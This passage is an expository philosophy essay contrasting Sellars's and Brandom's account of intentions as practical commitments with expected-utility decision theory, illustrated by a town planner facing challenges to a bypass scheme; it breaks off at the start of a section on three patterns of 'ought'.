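# Practical commitments and expected utility as models of agents whose goals can be revised

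## Two ways of describing an agent with goals

An agent is something that acts in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm or, on some accounts, an animal or a computer program. There are at least two quite different ways to describe one. The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom describe an agent who intends to do something as having taken on a commitment. Other people may ask for the agent's reasons, and the agent may defend the commitment or give it up. Decision theorists, who study choice mathematically, start from what the agent prefers. Their agent ranks the possible results of acting, judges how likely each is, and chooses the option that does best on average.

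Arguments about advanced artificial intelligence often assume the agent of decision theory, which maximizes expected utility. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents this to mathematicians as one of two standard views of agency. The other, from neuroscience, is that an agent acts to make its own predictions come true. Levine adds that agency comes in degrees, from a thermostat that pursues a temperature, to a chess engine that pursues checkmate, to a human being who chooses and revises goals. However, in Levine's formal version of the expected utility maximizer, each new observation changes the agent's beliefs but not the function that encodes its goals.

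Brandom (1998), in *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, treats believing and intending as two species of commitment. To believe something is to take it to be true, and to intend something is to commit oneself to making it true. A *practical commitment*, then, is an undertaking to act that has consequences for what else one may coherently do and believe, and for which others can ask reasons. Someone who has adequate reasons, or could supply them, has *entitlement* to the commitment. People can commit themselves without it. Brandom's model here is making a claim, and not making a promise: the agent owes the commitment to nobody in particular and can change her mind at any time, essentially without penalty. But as long as the commitment is in force it rules out some other plans and calls for the means to carry it through. (Brandom's name for keeping track of who has which commitments and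 entitlements is *scorekeeping*.)

Decision theory replaces the undertaking with numbers. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If an option *f* leads to outcome *x*ᵢ when event *E*ᵢ occurs, its *expected utility* is the sum of the utilities, each weighted by its probability:

EU(*f*) = Σ *p*(*E*ᵢ) · *u*(*x*ᵢ)

The agent chooses the option with the largest sum. Buchak explains in *Decision Theory* that one can recover the numbers from the agent's preferences between pairs of options, without relying on introspection, provided those preferences satisfy certain axioms.

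### The planner and the bypass

Suppose that a town planner intends to build a bypass to shorten journeys. Her case illustrates most of the terms that both models use. Her *belief* that the road will speed up traffic is true or false depending on how the world is. Her *desire* for shorter journeys inclines her to bring them about. She also has *preferences*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines as subjective evaluations of one thing relative to another. For example, she might rank the bypass above a wider high street.

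Her *intention* is a further state, in which she is settled on building the road, and it normally leads to action when the time comes. The philosopher Donald Davidson at first tried to do without such a state by analysing acting with an intention as acting from a favourable attitude together with a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that he changed his mind because a person can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no action yet to analyse. Likewise, the planner intends to build the road before the first surveyor goes out.

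The bypass is a *means*. If she wants shorter journeys for their own sake, they are a *final end*. One way to tell the two apart is to keep asking "Why?", a method that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, someone is chopping nuts because she is making a salad, and the questions continue until she has no further reason to give. A *norm* is a standard that an action can meet or fail to meet, such as a rule that planners must consult residents before building.

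At the consultation, three residents object.

- The *traffic challenge*: the road will not shorten journeys, because new traffic will fill it.
- The *marsh challenge*: the road would destroy a marsh that the planner has undertaken to protect.
- The *ends challenge*: shorter journeys are not worth pursuing for their own sake.

On the commitment model, all three challenges are the same type of move, in that each questions the planner's entitlement and calls for a reason or a withdrawal. The traffic challenge disputes a belief on which her reasoning relies. The marsh challenge points to a conflict between two of her practical commitments, so she cannot be entitled to both as they stand and has to drop one, amend one, or find another route. The ends challenge calls for a reason for her final end, where her reasons stop. She might answer that people with shorter journeys see more of their families,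 but then shorter journeys were not her final end, and the resident can ask the same thing about time with families.

The expected-utility model treats the three cases much less alike. Suppose the town as it is has utility 0, a road that shortens journeys has utility 60, and a road that fails to do so has utility −40, since it costs money. If the planner thinks the road has a 0.8 probability of shortening journeys, building it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 40 = 40, so she builds it. If the traffic challenge then persuades her that the probability is only 0.3, the expected utility falls to 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 40 = −10, and she does not build it, although her utilities are unchanged.

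The same calculation can include the loss of the marsh, and her earlier undertaking then affects the result only through the number she assigns to breaking it. Suppose she had not known where the route ran, still thinks the road has a 0.8 probability of working, and takes 70 off the utility of either outcome for losing the marsh. The expected utility of building is then 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−110) = −30. If she takes off only 20, the expected utility is 20 and she builds the road.

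In the ends challenge, the resident disputes the 60 itself, and no forecast bears on that. If the planner is persuaded to lower it to 5, building has an expected utility of −4 and she drops the scheme, but the change from 60 to 5 is not a step in the calculation.

*Preferences* draws a distinction that fits these cases: some preferences change because the agent's beliefs do, and others because the agent's basic evaluations do. A person who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities, for example, may well stop preferring fluoride toothpaste. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that much of what looks like changing taste, including addiction and fashion, is really people with stable preferences responding to new information, prices and incomes. If that were always true, a fixed utility function would not be much of a limitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy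 gives several reasons to doubt that it is. The plainest is that children grow out of their favourite activities, and it would be odd to say that only their beliefs about those activities had changed.

### Whether reasons rest on desires

Many philosophers would say that the ends challenge should leave the planner unmoved unless the resident can point to something else the planner wants. This view rests on the Humean theory of reasons. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) sets out, a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of her desires, and that desire is the source of the reason. "Reason" here means a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone to act. The theory is named after David Hume, although Schroeder, in *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, thinks there is an excellent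 case that Hume did not hold it.

Schroeder's example shows the appeal of the Humean view. Ronnie likes to dance and Bradley cannot stand to be near it, so the fact that there will be dancing at a party tonight is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. Something in their psychologies must explain the difference. The Humean holds that the kind of psychological state that explains Ronnie's reason explains every reason.

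The usual argument for this has two steps: nothing can be a reason for a person unless it could motivate her, and nothing can motivate her without a desire. Critics have attacked both steps, and Schroeder, who accepts a version of the theory, also thinks the argument is poor. He argues instead that if all reasons have a common explanation, the best place to look for it is among reasons that some people have and others lack, because we can compare the two groups to see what makes the difference. In Ronnie's case, the difference is psychological. Schroeder calls this argument highly defeasible, and it does depend on all reasons having a common explanation.

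The theory also makes moral reasons hard to explain. If Katie needs help, that seems to be a reason for anyone to help her, whatever they want. Humeans have had to explain this away, and some have concluded that moral requirements give reasons only to people who care about morality.

Brandom rejects the theory at an earlier point. Take the reasoning "Only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open my umbrella." A Humean will say that it leaves out the premise that the speaker wants to stay dry, because the reasoning would fail if the speaker wanted to get wet. According to Brandom, that shows only that the inference is *defeasible*, meaning that it is good as it stands but a further premise could undo it. Most everyday reasoning is defeasible, including reasoning about matters of fact. On his account, "I want to stay dry" expresses the speaker's acceptance of a whole family of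 inferences, rather than adding a hidden premise to one of them. Each inference goes from the fact that something would keep the speaker dry to doing it, whether that is opening an umbrella, standing under an awning or getting into a parked car.

Brandom then describes reasoning that follows other patterns. A bank employee on the way to work has a reason to wear a necktie because of her position. Anyone has a reason not to repeat gossip that would harm someone to no purpose. If the planner's undertaking to protect the marsh works like the bank's rule, it gives her a reason to protect the marsh whether or not she cares about marshes. A Humean can still add a desire to keep her word, but Brandom's argument makes that addition unnecessary, which is enough to shift the burden of proof to the Humean.

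The Humean theory and the expected-utility model are often used together, but neither requires the other. A utility function can represent the preferences of a planner who keeps her word out of duty as well as those of one who keeps it because she is fond of wading birds. Both the theory and the model treat reasoning as starting from ends the agent already has.

### What "open to revision" can mean

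People who call a goal open to revision may mean only that it can change. Nearly every goal is open to revision in this sense. Hormones and age alter what people want, the planner may lose interest in roads after a bad winter, and an engineer can overwrite a computer program's goal. These changes don't require the agent to find anything wrong with the old goal.

Or they may mean that the goal can change for reasons, so that the agent gives it up because of something she thinks counts against it. A planner who withdraws a scheme because of the findings of a traffic study has revised her goal for reasons. If she withdraws it because reading the study gave her a headache, she has not, although the council minutes might look the same in both cases.

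A more demanding idea is that the agent holds her goal subject to a standing duty to answer challenges to it. She can accept this duty and never change the goal. She may hear all three residents out, answer each of them well, and still build the road. Conversely, a planner might drop any scheme once convinced it was a mistake, yet think she owed the residents no explanation.

Brandom's agents are answerable in this demanding sense, since their entitlement can always be questioned. But he also lets them change their minds more or less freely, so they don't need a good reason every time they withdraw a commitment. The expected-utility maximizer routinely revises its means for reasons, as the traffic challenge showed, but its final ends are fixed, so it does not revise them in any of the three senses.

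### What a model of an agent is for

Whether the two models compete depends on what they are used for. A model of an agent might be used to predict the agent's behaviour, to determine what it would be rational for the agent to do, or to explain what makes it an agent. Buchak finds all three uses in the literature on decision theory and calls them descriptive, normative and interpretive.

In *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez argues that no single version of decision theory can guide an agent's choices, assess them, and also predict and explain them. One of his cases is a surgeon whose patient is a murderer. The surgeon attaches different utilities to "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives", which describe the same state of affairs. Predicting what the surgeon will do requires counting these as two outcomes, but judging whether the surgeon is being reasonable may require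 counting them as one. Buchak (2009), in a review with the same title as the book, finds this part largely convincing. She is less sure of Bermúdez's further claim that these tasks depend on one another so closely that decision theory can do none of them. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, would treat utilities as real features of people's minds when describing them, but as mere representations of preference when saying how they ought to choose.

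The two models can be compatible when the aim is prediction. A reporter might forecast the planner's next move from a good estimate of her utilities, while her opponents keep a list of everything she has committed to doing and hold her to it. The estimate and the list could both be accurate, and the list would probably improve the forecast.

The two descriptions can conflict over what counts as rational. Suppose the planner dismisses the ends challenge and her preferences are consistent. She has made no mistake by the standard of expected utility, but by Brandom's she may be keeping a commitment to which she is not entitled. Someone could still accept both standards by treating consistency and answerability as separate requirements. The conflict is unavoidable only if maximizing is all there is to practical rationality, a position Brandom attributes to philosophers such as David Gauthier.

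The two accounts disagree most about what an agent is. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as rational, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and expecting it to act on them. He argues that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really does have beliefs, so successful prediction settles whether it has a mind. The strategy works on people, on chess computers and, in a modest way, on thermostats. For Brandom, rational creatures are set apart by taking part in giving and asking for reasons. A thermostat can't do this, so it counts as an agent at most on Dennett's account, whereas the planner counts as one on both.

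## How intentions enter into reasoning in Sellars

Brandom's account builds on the work of his older colleague Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89), who wanted to explain how reasoning can lead to action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, the moral philosophers of his day tended to explain either the reasoning or the action, but not both. Some treated moral judgments as beliefs, which explained how people could argue about them but not why the conclusions moved anyone to act. The emotivists treated them as expressions of approval or disapproval, which explained the motivation but left little to reason about. R. M. Hare analysed them as commands, but Sellars did not think commands had a logic.

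Sellars gave intentions the central place in practical reasoning. An intention moves the person who has it to act. It also has a content, such as *that I build the bypass*, whose implications the person can work out.

### "Shall" and "will"

A planner who says "I shall build the bypass" may be predicting that she will build it, because she knows the minister is about to order the road, or she may be expressing her intention to build it. Sellars keeps "shall" for expressing an intention and "will" for the simple future, as Klemick explains in *Sellars' Metaethical Quasi-Realism*.

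Reporting an intention is different again. "I intend to build the bypass" describes the planner's state of mind, so it is true or false, and a journalist could say the same of her. "I shall build the bypass" is neither true nor false, in roughly the way that "Ouch!" is neither true nor false while "I am in pain" is one or the other. Unlike "Ouch!", though, it has a content she can reason with. Sellars marks this off with brackets:

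Shall [I will build the bypass]

She can also intend not to build it, which she would express as "Shall [I will not build the bypass]". But Sellars rules out "Not shall [I will build the bypass]" as nonsense. She can describe herself as having no such intention, but she can't express an intention she doesn't have.

People also have intentions about how things are to be, including what others do. The planner may intend that the contractor finish by June. Sellars writes such intentions as "It shall be the case that ...", and takes them to mean roughly that, other things being equal, the speaker will do what is necessary to make it so. The planner's intention about the contractor can lead to action only through something she can do herself, such as putting a penalty clause in the contract.

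A *volition* is an intention to do something now. "I shall start work in March" expresses an intention, and when March arrives it becomes "I shall start work now", which normally comes with at least the beginnings of action. Sellars thought this connection to action was part of the meaning of "shall", so a child who says "Now I shall raise my hand" but has no tendency to raise it has not yet learned the word.

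In a 1967 lecture quoted in O'Shea's *Thought, Freedom, and Embodiment in Kant and Sellars* (2017), Sellars said we can think of intentions, "somewhat metaphorically, as practical commitments". On this view, volitions are commitments to do something here and now. Sellars compared volitions with perceptual judgments. In perception the world acts on our thoughts through the senses, and in volition our thoughts act on the world through our capacity to move.

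The word "metaphorically" probably reflects a contrast that Sellars drew elsewhere. A promise binds the speaker and a command binds its recipient, but forming an intention does neither. In a passage that Thorpe (2024) quotes in *Guyer, Sellars and Kant on the Dignity and Value of Freedom*, Sellars denies that deciding what to do is giving oneself an instruction, just as making up one's mind about a fact is not informing oneself of it. So someone who has only formed an intention has not yet given anyone a claim on her. Brandom takes the word "commitment" more literally and brings in other people who keep track of what she is committed to.

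Elizabeth Anscombe's work suggests an objection to volitions. She held that an action is intentional because one can ask the agent "Why are you doing that?" and get a reason, not because a mental event comes before it. The planner may spend two years building the bypass and seldom think "I shall now build", yet she is building it intentionally throughout. The best reply for Sellars is that a volition is a thought no one can have without some tendency to act on it, rather than an inner announcement that may or may not be attached to a movement. This answers part of the objection, but Sellars still held that volitions cause behaviour, and he would need to explain how one volition can guide two years of work. His logic of intentions does not depend on the answer, since it deals only with what people intend.

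### Two rules for reasoning with intentions

An ideally rational being, Sellars wrote, would intend whatever its intentions imply, just as it would believe whatever its beliefs imply. This gives the first rule:

"Shall (A)" implies "Shall (B)" if and only if "A" implies "B".

In Thorpe's example, someone intends to make dinner, but there is no food in the fridge and the only way to make dinner is to go shopping. Insofar as he is rational, he then intends to go shopping. Sellars allows that real people may fall short of this. They may intend to make dinner without intending to go shopping, and may even intend not to go.

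The dinner example relies on a fact about the fridge, and facts need a rule of their own. Sellars allows words such as "and" and "if" only inside the brackets, so a person cannot simply write a fact next to an intention and combine the two. The second rule, which he called So-be-it, brings the fact inside:

"Shall be [φ]" and "p" imply "Shall be [φ and p]".

Here φ is up to the agent and p is not. Suppose the planner intends to build the bypass and learns that the only route runs through the marsh. So-be-it gives "It shall be the case that I build the bypass and the only route runs through the marsh". Those two things together imply that the marsh disappears, so the first rule gives "It shall be the case that the marsh disappears".

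That sounds wrong, because she may hate to lose the marsh. Sellars holds that she settles on a whole state of affairs, including the parts she doesn't want, but his notation does not distinguish what she aims at from what she puts up with. The notation does show the conflict in the marsh challenge. Because she has undertaken to protect the marsh, she also has the intention "It shall be the case that the marsh survives", and her two intentions cannot both be fulfilled. The rules do not determine which one she should give up.

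Another difficulty, which Jeremy Koons raises in the *Introduction* to his 2019 book on Sellars's ethics, is that there is usually more than one way to achieve an end. In *Science and Metaphysics* (1968), Sellars based practical reasoning on laws stating that, in certain circumstances, doing one thing is causally necessary for bringing about another. But a planner might be able to shorten journeys by building a bypass, widening the high street or painting a bus lane. If these are the only ways to do it, her intention to shorten journeys implies only that she shall do at least one of these things.

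Koons also thinks that parts of Sellars's ethical theory rely on a formalism that Sellars rejected elsewhere. Sellars insisted that much good reasoning does not depend on logical form. For example, "It is raining, so the street will be wet" is good reasoning because of what the words mean, and needs no hidden premise (he called this a *material inference*). Because the rejection of formalism is more central to Sellars's philosophy, Koons would revise the ethics, while preserving as much of it as possible. Koons's model of practical reasoning uses material inferences that allow for exceptions. It also borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman the idea that intentions are parts of incomplete plans, which people fill in as they go.

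A defender of Sellars can reply that the first rule uses only the word "implies", and that Sellars never restricted implication to formal logic. This reply works for the rule but not for the claim about causally necessary means. It also changes how the rules work together, because if the implications are defeasible, any fact that the planner brings in through So-be-it may defeat one of them. For example, "I shall shorten journeys, so I shall build the bypass" might be good reasoning until the planner takes the marsh into account.

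### From scenarios to a choice

In "On Reasoning About Values" (1980), Sellars describes how someone gets from several purposes to one action. Suppose the planner has to decide what to do next spring. She starts by elaborating the alternatives. She joins her separate purposes together with "and", uses So-be-it to add the relevant facts, and draws out the implications. She might end up with these:

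- Shall be [I build the bypass, which means that journeys get shorter, the marsh disappears and I break my undertaking to protect it]?
- Shall be [I widen the high street, which means that journeys get slightly shorter, the marsh survives and some shops lose their forecourts]?
- Shall be [I leave the roads alone, which means that journeys stay as they are and the money is there for the school roof]?

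The question marks are Sellars's own. Next she chooses one, or stays undecided. If she chooses the high street, she drops the consequences, which leaves "Shall be [I widen the high street next spring]". From this she gets an intention to act, "Shall [I widen the high street next spring]". When spring comes, she widens it, or at least tries to, unless she has changed her mind.

Most of the reasoning comes before the choice. Sellars described practical reasoning as essentially elaborating alternative scenarios for a choice. If a resident convinces her that new traffic will fill the bypass, she has to rewrite the first scenario, and the marsh challenge adds two clauses to it. But neither rule removes a question mark. She can use them to find that a scenario is impossible or that it conflicts with something else she intends, but a conflicting scenario remains available if she is willing to drop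 the other intention.

A theory of choice could therefore fill the gap, and expected utility is an obvious candidate. It would rank the finished scenarios as options. On one set of figures from the planner's earlier calculation, which subtracted 70 for losing the marsh, building the bypass had an expected utility of −30 and leaving the town as it was had 0. She would then at least reject the bypass. A rule such as "never break an undertaking" could also fill the gap, and it would reject the bypass without any figures.

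Up to this point, Sellars's model and the decision theorist's are compatible. Sellars explains how the planner arrives at her options and what happens after she has chosen one, and expected utility explains how she chooses. The fit is imperfect because So-be-it adds plain facts to a scenario, but the planner is only fairly confident that the bypass will shorten journeys. The scenario would have to include her probabilities as well.

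Sellars's account and expected utility theory differ over what makes a choice reasonable. A ranking by expected utility depends on utilities that come from the planner's own preferences. Sellars asked whether someone choosing between fully worked-out scenarios could have a reason that did not come down to what she happened to want, and he looked for an answer in the word "ought".

### Why wanting something is not enough

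People often say things like "If you want to be there by noon, you ought to take the early train." It would be natural to think that anyone who does want to be there by noon therefore ought to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example that shows why this does not follow:

If Harry wants his inheritance now, he ought to kill his father.
Harry wants his inheritance now.

Nobody concludes that Harry ought to kill his father. According to Sellars, this is because the first sentence gives only "logical advice". It means that the intention "Shall [Harry gets his inheritance now]" implies the intention "Shall [Harry kills his father]", given that there is no other way for him to get it. This implication holds whether or not Harry wants the money. It isn't a recommendation of either intention, since Harry can satisfy it by killing his father or by waiting.

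The same goes for the bypass. A traffic engineer may be right that the planner ought to build it if she wants shorter journeys, and she may want them very much, but it does not follow that she ought to build it. Here Sellars differs somewhat from the Humean theory, on which her desire for shorter journeys would be a source of reasons to build.

To get an unconditional "ought", Sellars needed an intention that is reasonable in itself, or *categorically reasonable*. He thought that implication might preserve reasonableness between intentions, as it preserves truth between beliefs. If so, one such intention would be enough, because the facts would determine what else it was reasonable to intend.

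Sellars's first candidates failed. Being psychologically unable to give up an intention does not make it reasonable. He thought the intention that *I* promote everyone's welfare was worthy, but it still depends on my being benevolent, and other people may not be.

Intentions of the form "I shall" also raise a problem for explaining "ought", because two people's intentions can conflict without contradicting each other. If the planner says "I shall build the bypass" and a resident answers "You shall not", the resident has expressed his own intention to do what it takes to stop her, but he hasn't contradicted her. But if she says that she ought to build it and he says that it is not the case that she ought to, they can't both be right. So an account of "ought" in terms of intentions needs intentions that can contradict each other.

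### Intending as one of us

Sellars's solution was the *we-intention*, which a person has as a member of a group and not just on her own behalf. An American may intend, as a citizen, that the winners of the last election take office, even if the prospect horrifies her personally. When two people each say "We shall save the marsh", meaning the same "we", they express the same intention. If a third member of the group says "We shall not save the marsh", she contradicts them.

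Some groups exist only because their members share an intention. Klemick takes an example from Sellars, the Whooping Crane Preservation Society. The society would not exist if its members did not intend that they shall promote the survival of the whooping crane. From a member's point of view, then, neither this intention nor anything it implies is optional. If the cranes will die out unless somebody guards the nests, the members ought to make sure somebody does.

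Sellars thought that morality works in the same way, with a much larger group. People form a moral community by thinking of each other as "one of us" and willing the common good from that standpoint. Their basic intention is "It shall*we* be the case that our welfare is maximized", where the subscript marks the shared "shall". He saw no reason to exclude any rational being from the "we". Someone who says that the planner ought to build the bypass is therefore saying, as one of us, that she shall build it because our welfare requires it.

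This would give the planner a reason for choosing between her scenarios that does not depend on her own wants. It would also let the third resident, who said that shorter journeys were not worth pursuing for their own sake, challenge her by asking what they do for the town's welfare. If the planner cannot answer, she has a reason to give up the goal.

Thorpe calls Sellars's argument for welfare unconvincing, and cites Paul Guyer's point that ideas of happiness conflict, both between people and within one person. The commuters and the birdwatchers would describe the town's welfare differently, so the planner's choice is still not easy. Thorpe suggests that a follower of Kant should start instead from something like the freedom of each person to set ends, or a community under laws that every member could endorse. Either might lead the planner to choose a different road.

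### What ought-statements do

On the usual reading, which Klemick defends, Sellars thinks that moral ought-statements *express* we-intentions, so "ought" is a special case of "we shall". This reading is attractive because it explains why moral judgments move people, since intentions do. The texts also support it, as Sellars says in several places that "ought" is a special case of "shall".

But people can think "We ought to do this, and we shall not", as Stovall points out in *Understanding What We Ought and Shall Do*. The Hebrew prophets, for example, tore their clothes over communities that did what they knew they ought not to do. If "ought" just meant "we shall", the thought would become "We shall do this, and we shall not", which is a contradiction.

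Permission is also hard to express in Sellars's logic. "The planner may build the bypass" means "It is not the case that the planner ought not to build the bypass". If "ought" is a form of "shall", this requires a "not" in front of a "shall", which Sellars had ruled out. Koons agrees that the logic as it stands cannot construct permissibility, and revises it.

A rival reading takes ought-statements to be *about* intentions, as claims that one intention implies another. An example is "If Harry wants his inheritance now, he ought to kill his father." This reading makes the difficult cases easier to explain. Someone who says "We ought to, and we shall not" recognizes what our shared intention implies but does not intend it, which is irrational but intelligible. Statements of permission can be understood as denials that such an implication holds.

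The rival reading weakens the link between "ought" and action. Someone can notice that one intention implies another without being moved to act, and Sellars held that "I ought to do it" makes a positive assessment of the intention to do it. A defender of the rival reading could answer that the moral "ought" states what follows from an intention the members of the community already have, so it moves them for the same reason that learning about a necessary means does. It would not move people outside the community, but it would not move them on the usual reading either.

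Stovall offers a repair that stays closer to the usual reading. He uses one set of plans for what a person thinks she ought to do and another for what she intends to do, or "shall" do. The "ought" plans also record how she makes each choice. She chooses *single-mindedly*, which corresponds to an obligation, when she rejects everything incompatible with her choice. She chooses *indifferently*, which corresponds to a permission, when she could have chosen something else without changing any of her single-minded choices. For example, a planner might single-mindedly choose to consult the residents but be indifferent between holding the meeting on Tuesday and on Thursday. Her "shall" plans record only that she is holding it on Tuesday.

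If she thinks that she ought to consult them and intends not to, the two sets of plans conflict, but each is intelligible. This handles the prophets and the permissions and keeps the idea that "ought" and "shall" both express plans for action, but it requires giving up the simple equation of "ought" with "we shall". For conditional oughts such as Harry's, the rival reading is hard to improve on, since it is Sellars's own analysis. The choice is closer for moral oughts, because Sellars's explicit statements support the usual reading, although the rival has the better logic.

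### The step Sellars could not prove

Either reading raises the question of why anyone should belong to the moral community. Members of the Whooping Crane Preservation Society intend to save the crane, but their intention doesn't oblige someone who has never joined to guard nests.

In papers published between 1963 and 1967, Sellars replied that nobody can live a full life without being able to care about other people for themselves. Intelligent self-love therefore supports love of one's neighbour, which in turn supports the moral point of view. In *Science and Metaphysics* he tried a different argument, which needs two premises:

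1. Anyone who thinks of herself as rational accepts, at least implicitly, that the same standards of good reasoning bind her and every other rational being.
2. The shared intention to promote our welfare as reasoners implies the shared intention to promote our welfare in general.

If both premises were true, anyone who thought of herself as rational would already think of herself as a member of the moral community, whether she realized it or not. Sellars found the first premise plausible. He did not claim to have an argument for the second, and he called the overall argument "incomplete".

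The second premise is difficult because a mathematician may want everyone to reason well, and be glad to correct a stranger's proof, without caring whether the stranger has enough to eat. The reply that hungry people reason badly supports feeding them only as far as their reasoning requires, which is much less than promoting their welfare in general.

Later philosophers have tried to close the gap in other ways. Koons argues that a person can reason only because she takes part in social practices, and that these practices depend on collective attitudes, including we-intentions. On this view, nobody starts as a solitary reasoner who must then be persuaded to join a group. Thorpe appeals instead to each person's power to demand that others include her in their "we", and proposes treating the existence of this power as a presupposition of morality. Koons's argument would show that the planner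 belongs to some "we", but further argument is needed to show that she belongs to one that includes everyone. Thorpe's argument helps only with someone who already takes morality seriously.

Sellars therefore partly answers the ends challenge. If the planner thinks of herself as one of the townspeople, the resident can argue that shorter journeys do not serve the good they all intend, and she may give up her goal for that reason. If she answers that she was speaking only for herself, he can still criticize her forecasts and her consistency, but Sellars has not shown that she is making a mistake.

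## How a practical commitment is undertaken, challenged and withdrawn in Brandom

Sellars left the planner free to say that she was speaking only for herself. Brandom thinks that anyone who makes claims and forms intentions already takes part in a practice in which people ask each other for reasons, so others can still challenge her. He does not try to argue her into a moral community. She need not care about anyone's welfare, as Sellars's community required, but she does have to respond when somebody gives her cause to doubt one of her commitments. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), his main work, Brandom compares this practice to a game in which every player keeps the score.

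### Keeping score at the consultation

Brandom's comparison of conversation to scorekeeping comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who suggested in 1979 that a remark changes the state of a conversation much as a run changes the score in baseball. Brandom's score consists of commitments and entitlements. As Fossen explains in *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism*, each participant keeps a separate account for everyone present, including herself, and participants' accounts of the same person can differ.

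*Inferential Authority in Practical Reasoning* (Canale, 2025) lists three relations that a scorekeeper uses to update an account. First, one commitment can bring another with it, as a commitment to building the bypass brings a commitment to buying the land. Second, entitlement to one claim can carry over to another, though only provisionally. If the planner is entitled to say that the road will take lorries off the high street, she is normally entitled to say that it will speed up the buses there. Third, a commitment can rule out entitlement to something else. A planner committed to covering the marsh with asphalt is not entitled to say that the marsh will survive.

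Because of these relations, people usually have commitments they don't know about. When the planner adopts her route, a resident with a better map may *attribute* to her a commitment to destroying the marsh. In his view she has *undertaken* it, although she does not yet *acknowledge* it. Much of a consultation consists of attempts to get her to acknowledge commitments that others already attribute to her. They can infer her commitments from what she does as well as from what she says. If she orders the asphalt early, for example, they may conclude that she believes the council will approve the road.

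The table gives the score as the council clerk might keep it, supposing that the planner has good answers to the first two challenges.

| Move | Her commitments | Her entitlements | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner announces the scheme | Build the bypass, shorten journeys, protect the marsh | All three, by default | She adds the bypass to two older commitments |
| Traffic challenge: a resident reports that the next town's bypass filled up within two years | The same three | Shorten journeys, protect the marsh | Her forecast is in doubt, and the bypass depends on it |
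| She produces a study of her own town's traffic | The same three | All three | The study supports the forecast |
| Marsh challenge: a resident shows that the road would destroy the marsh | The same three, which now conflict | Shorten journeys, and at most one of the others | She has to drop or amend something |
| She puts the road on a viaduct above the marsh | Build the viaduct, shorten journeys, protect the marsh | All three | She has amended one commitment |
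| Ends challenge: a resident argues that shorter journeys are not worth pursuing for their own sake | The same three | Protect the marsh | She needs a reason for her end, and the viaduct depends on it |

In the last row, she is committed to building a road but no longer entitled to build it. Losing the entitlement doesn't cancel the commitment, and the clerk can't withdraw it for her. A stubborn planner could stay in this position for years. But the clerk will no longer count her commitment to the road as a good reason for anything else, such as buying the land.

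A heckler cannot put the planner in that position merely by objecting. *Making It Explicit* treats many commitments as entitled by default, because nobody would be entitled to anything if every commitment needed a reason and every reason needed another. People treat "There have been black dogs" and "I have ten fingers" as in good standing until something casts doubt on them. A challenge needs entitlement too, and the challenger usually makes it by claiming something incompatible with what the other person has said. The planner can therefore ask the first resident why he thinks traffic will fill her road. If he had said nothing about the next town, the clerk could have left her score unchanged.

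Once a challenge is in good standing, she has a duty to answer it. Brandom writes in *Articulating Reasons* that someone who makes a claim lets others use it as a premise and takes responsibility for showing, in suitable circumstances, that she is entitled to it. She can give a reason or refer the question to someone whose word she relied on, such as her traffic engineer. The reasons do not have to stop at any fixed point. As Canale explains, they can stop at any premise that nobody in that setting has cause to question.

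This gives final ends some protection. The third resident can't remove the planner's entitlement just by asking "Why?" until she runs out of answers. He might succeed if he can report that the last road scheme shortened journeys but made people happier only if they spent the extra time with their families. That would be some evidence that the time with families was what mattered.

### Why the umbrella needs no hidden desire

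The planner reasons from facts to an intention, and a Humean will want to add a desire as a premise, as with "It is raining, so I shall open my umbrella". Brandom thinks the umbrella inference is good without a hidden premise, like Sellars's inference from rain to wet streets. He also thinks that good inference is a more basic notion than formal validity. If we can already recognize good inferences, we can pick out the formally valid ones as those that stay good however we replace their non-logical words. If we start from formal validity, we have no similar way to recover the other good inferences. On this view, the word "if" lets people state that they accept an inference, rather than supplying a missing premise.

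The Humean's evidence for a hidden desire was that the umbrella inference fails for someone who wants to get wet. Brandom's answer was that the inference is merely defeasible, and he supports it with a series of inferences about a match:

1. I strike this dry, well-made match, so it will light.
2. I strike it in a very strong electromagnetic field, so it will not light.
3. I strike it in such a field but inside a Faraday cage, which keeps the field out, so it will light.
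4. I do all this in a room without oxygen, so it will not light.

Each inference is good as it stands, but each of the first three stops being good when we add the next fact. Suppose the first had the hidden premise "There is no strong field". The third shows that this premise would be too strong, because a match in a cage can light despite the field. The hidden premise would have to be "There is no strong field, unless there is a cage, unless there is no oxygen", and so on. Nobody could finish it, or say in advance what belongs in it. Adding "other things being equal" does not help, because this only acknowledges that there are exceptions.

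So a fact, such as a wish to get wet, can defeat an inference even if nobody denied that fact in making the inference.

A Humean can accept all this and reply that a reason may depend on a desire that the reasoning doesn't mention. The match inference works without a premise about oxygen, even though the match needs oxygen to light. Similarly, a person might reason from the rain to opening her umbrella without thinking about her desires, although the rain would give her no reason to open it if she had no desire to stay dry. Someone who doesn't care whether she gets wet has no wish to get wet that could defeat the inference, yet "It is raining, so I shall open my umbrella" still seems to be poor reasoning for her.

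Brandom could count a person's indifference to getting wet as one more fact that defeats the umbrella inference. He also says that treating this inference and others like it as good for someone implicitly attributes to her a preference for staying dry, so a scorekeeper who knew that she was indifferent would not accept them. He thereby concedes that whether such inferences are good depends on what people prefer. His argument works against Humeans who add a desire to the premises of every piece of practical reasoning, but not against those who, like Schroeder, use desires to explain why some people have a reason that others lack. To answer them, he needs reasons that do not vary with people's preferences.

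### Three patterns of "ought"

The bank employee's necktie and the harmful gossip are meant to be examples of such reasons. Brandom distinguishes them from the umbrella example by asking which agents a scorekeeper would accept each inference for.

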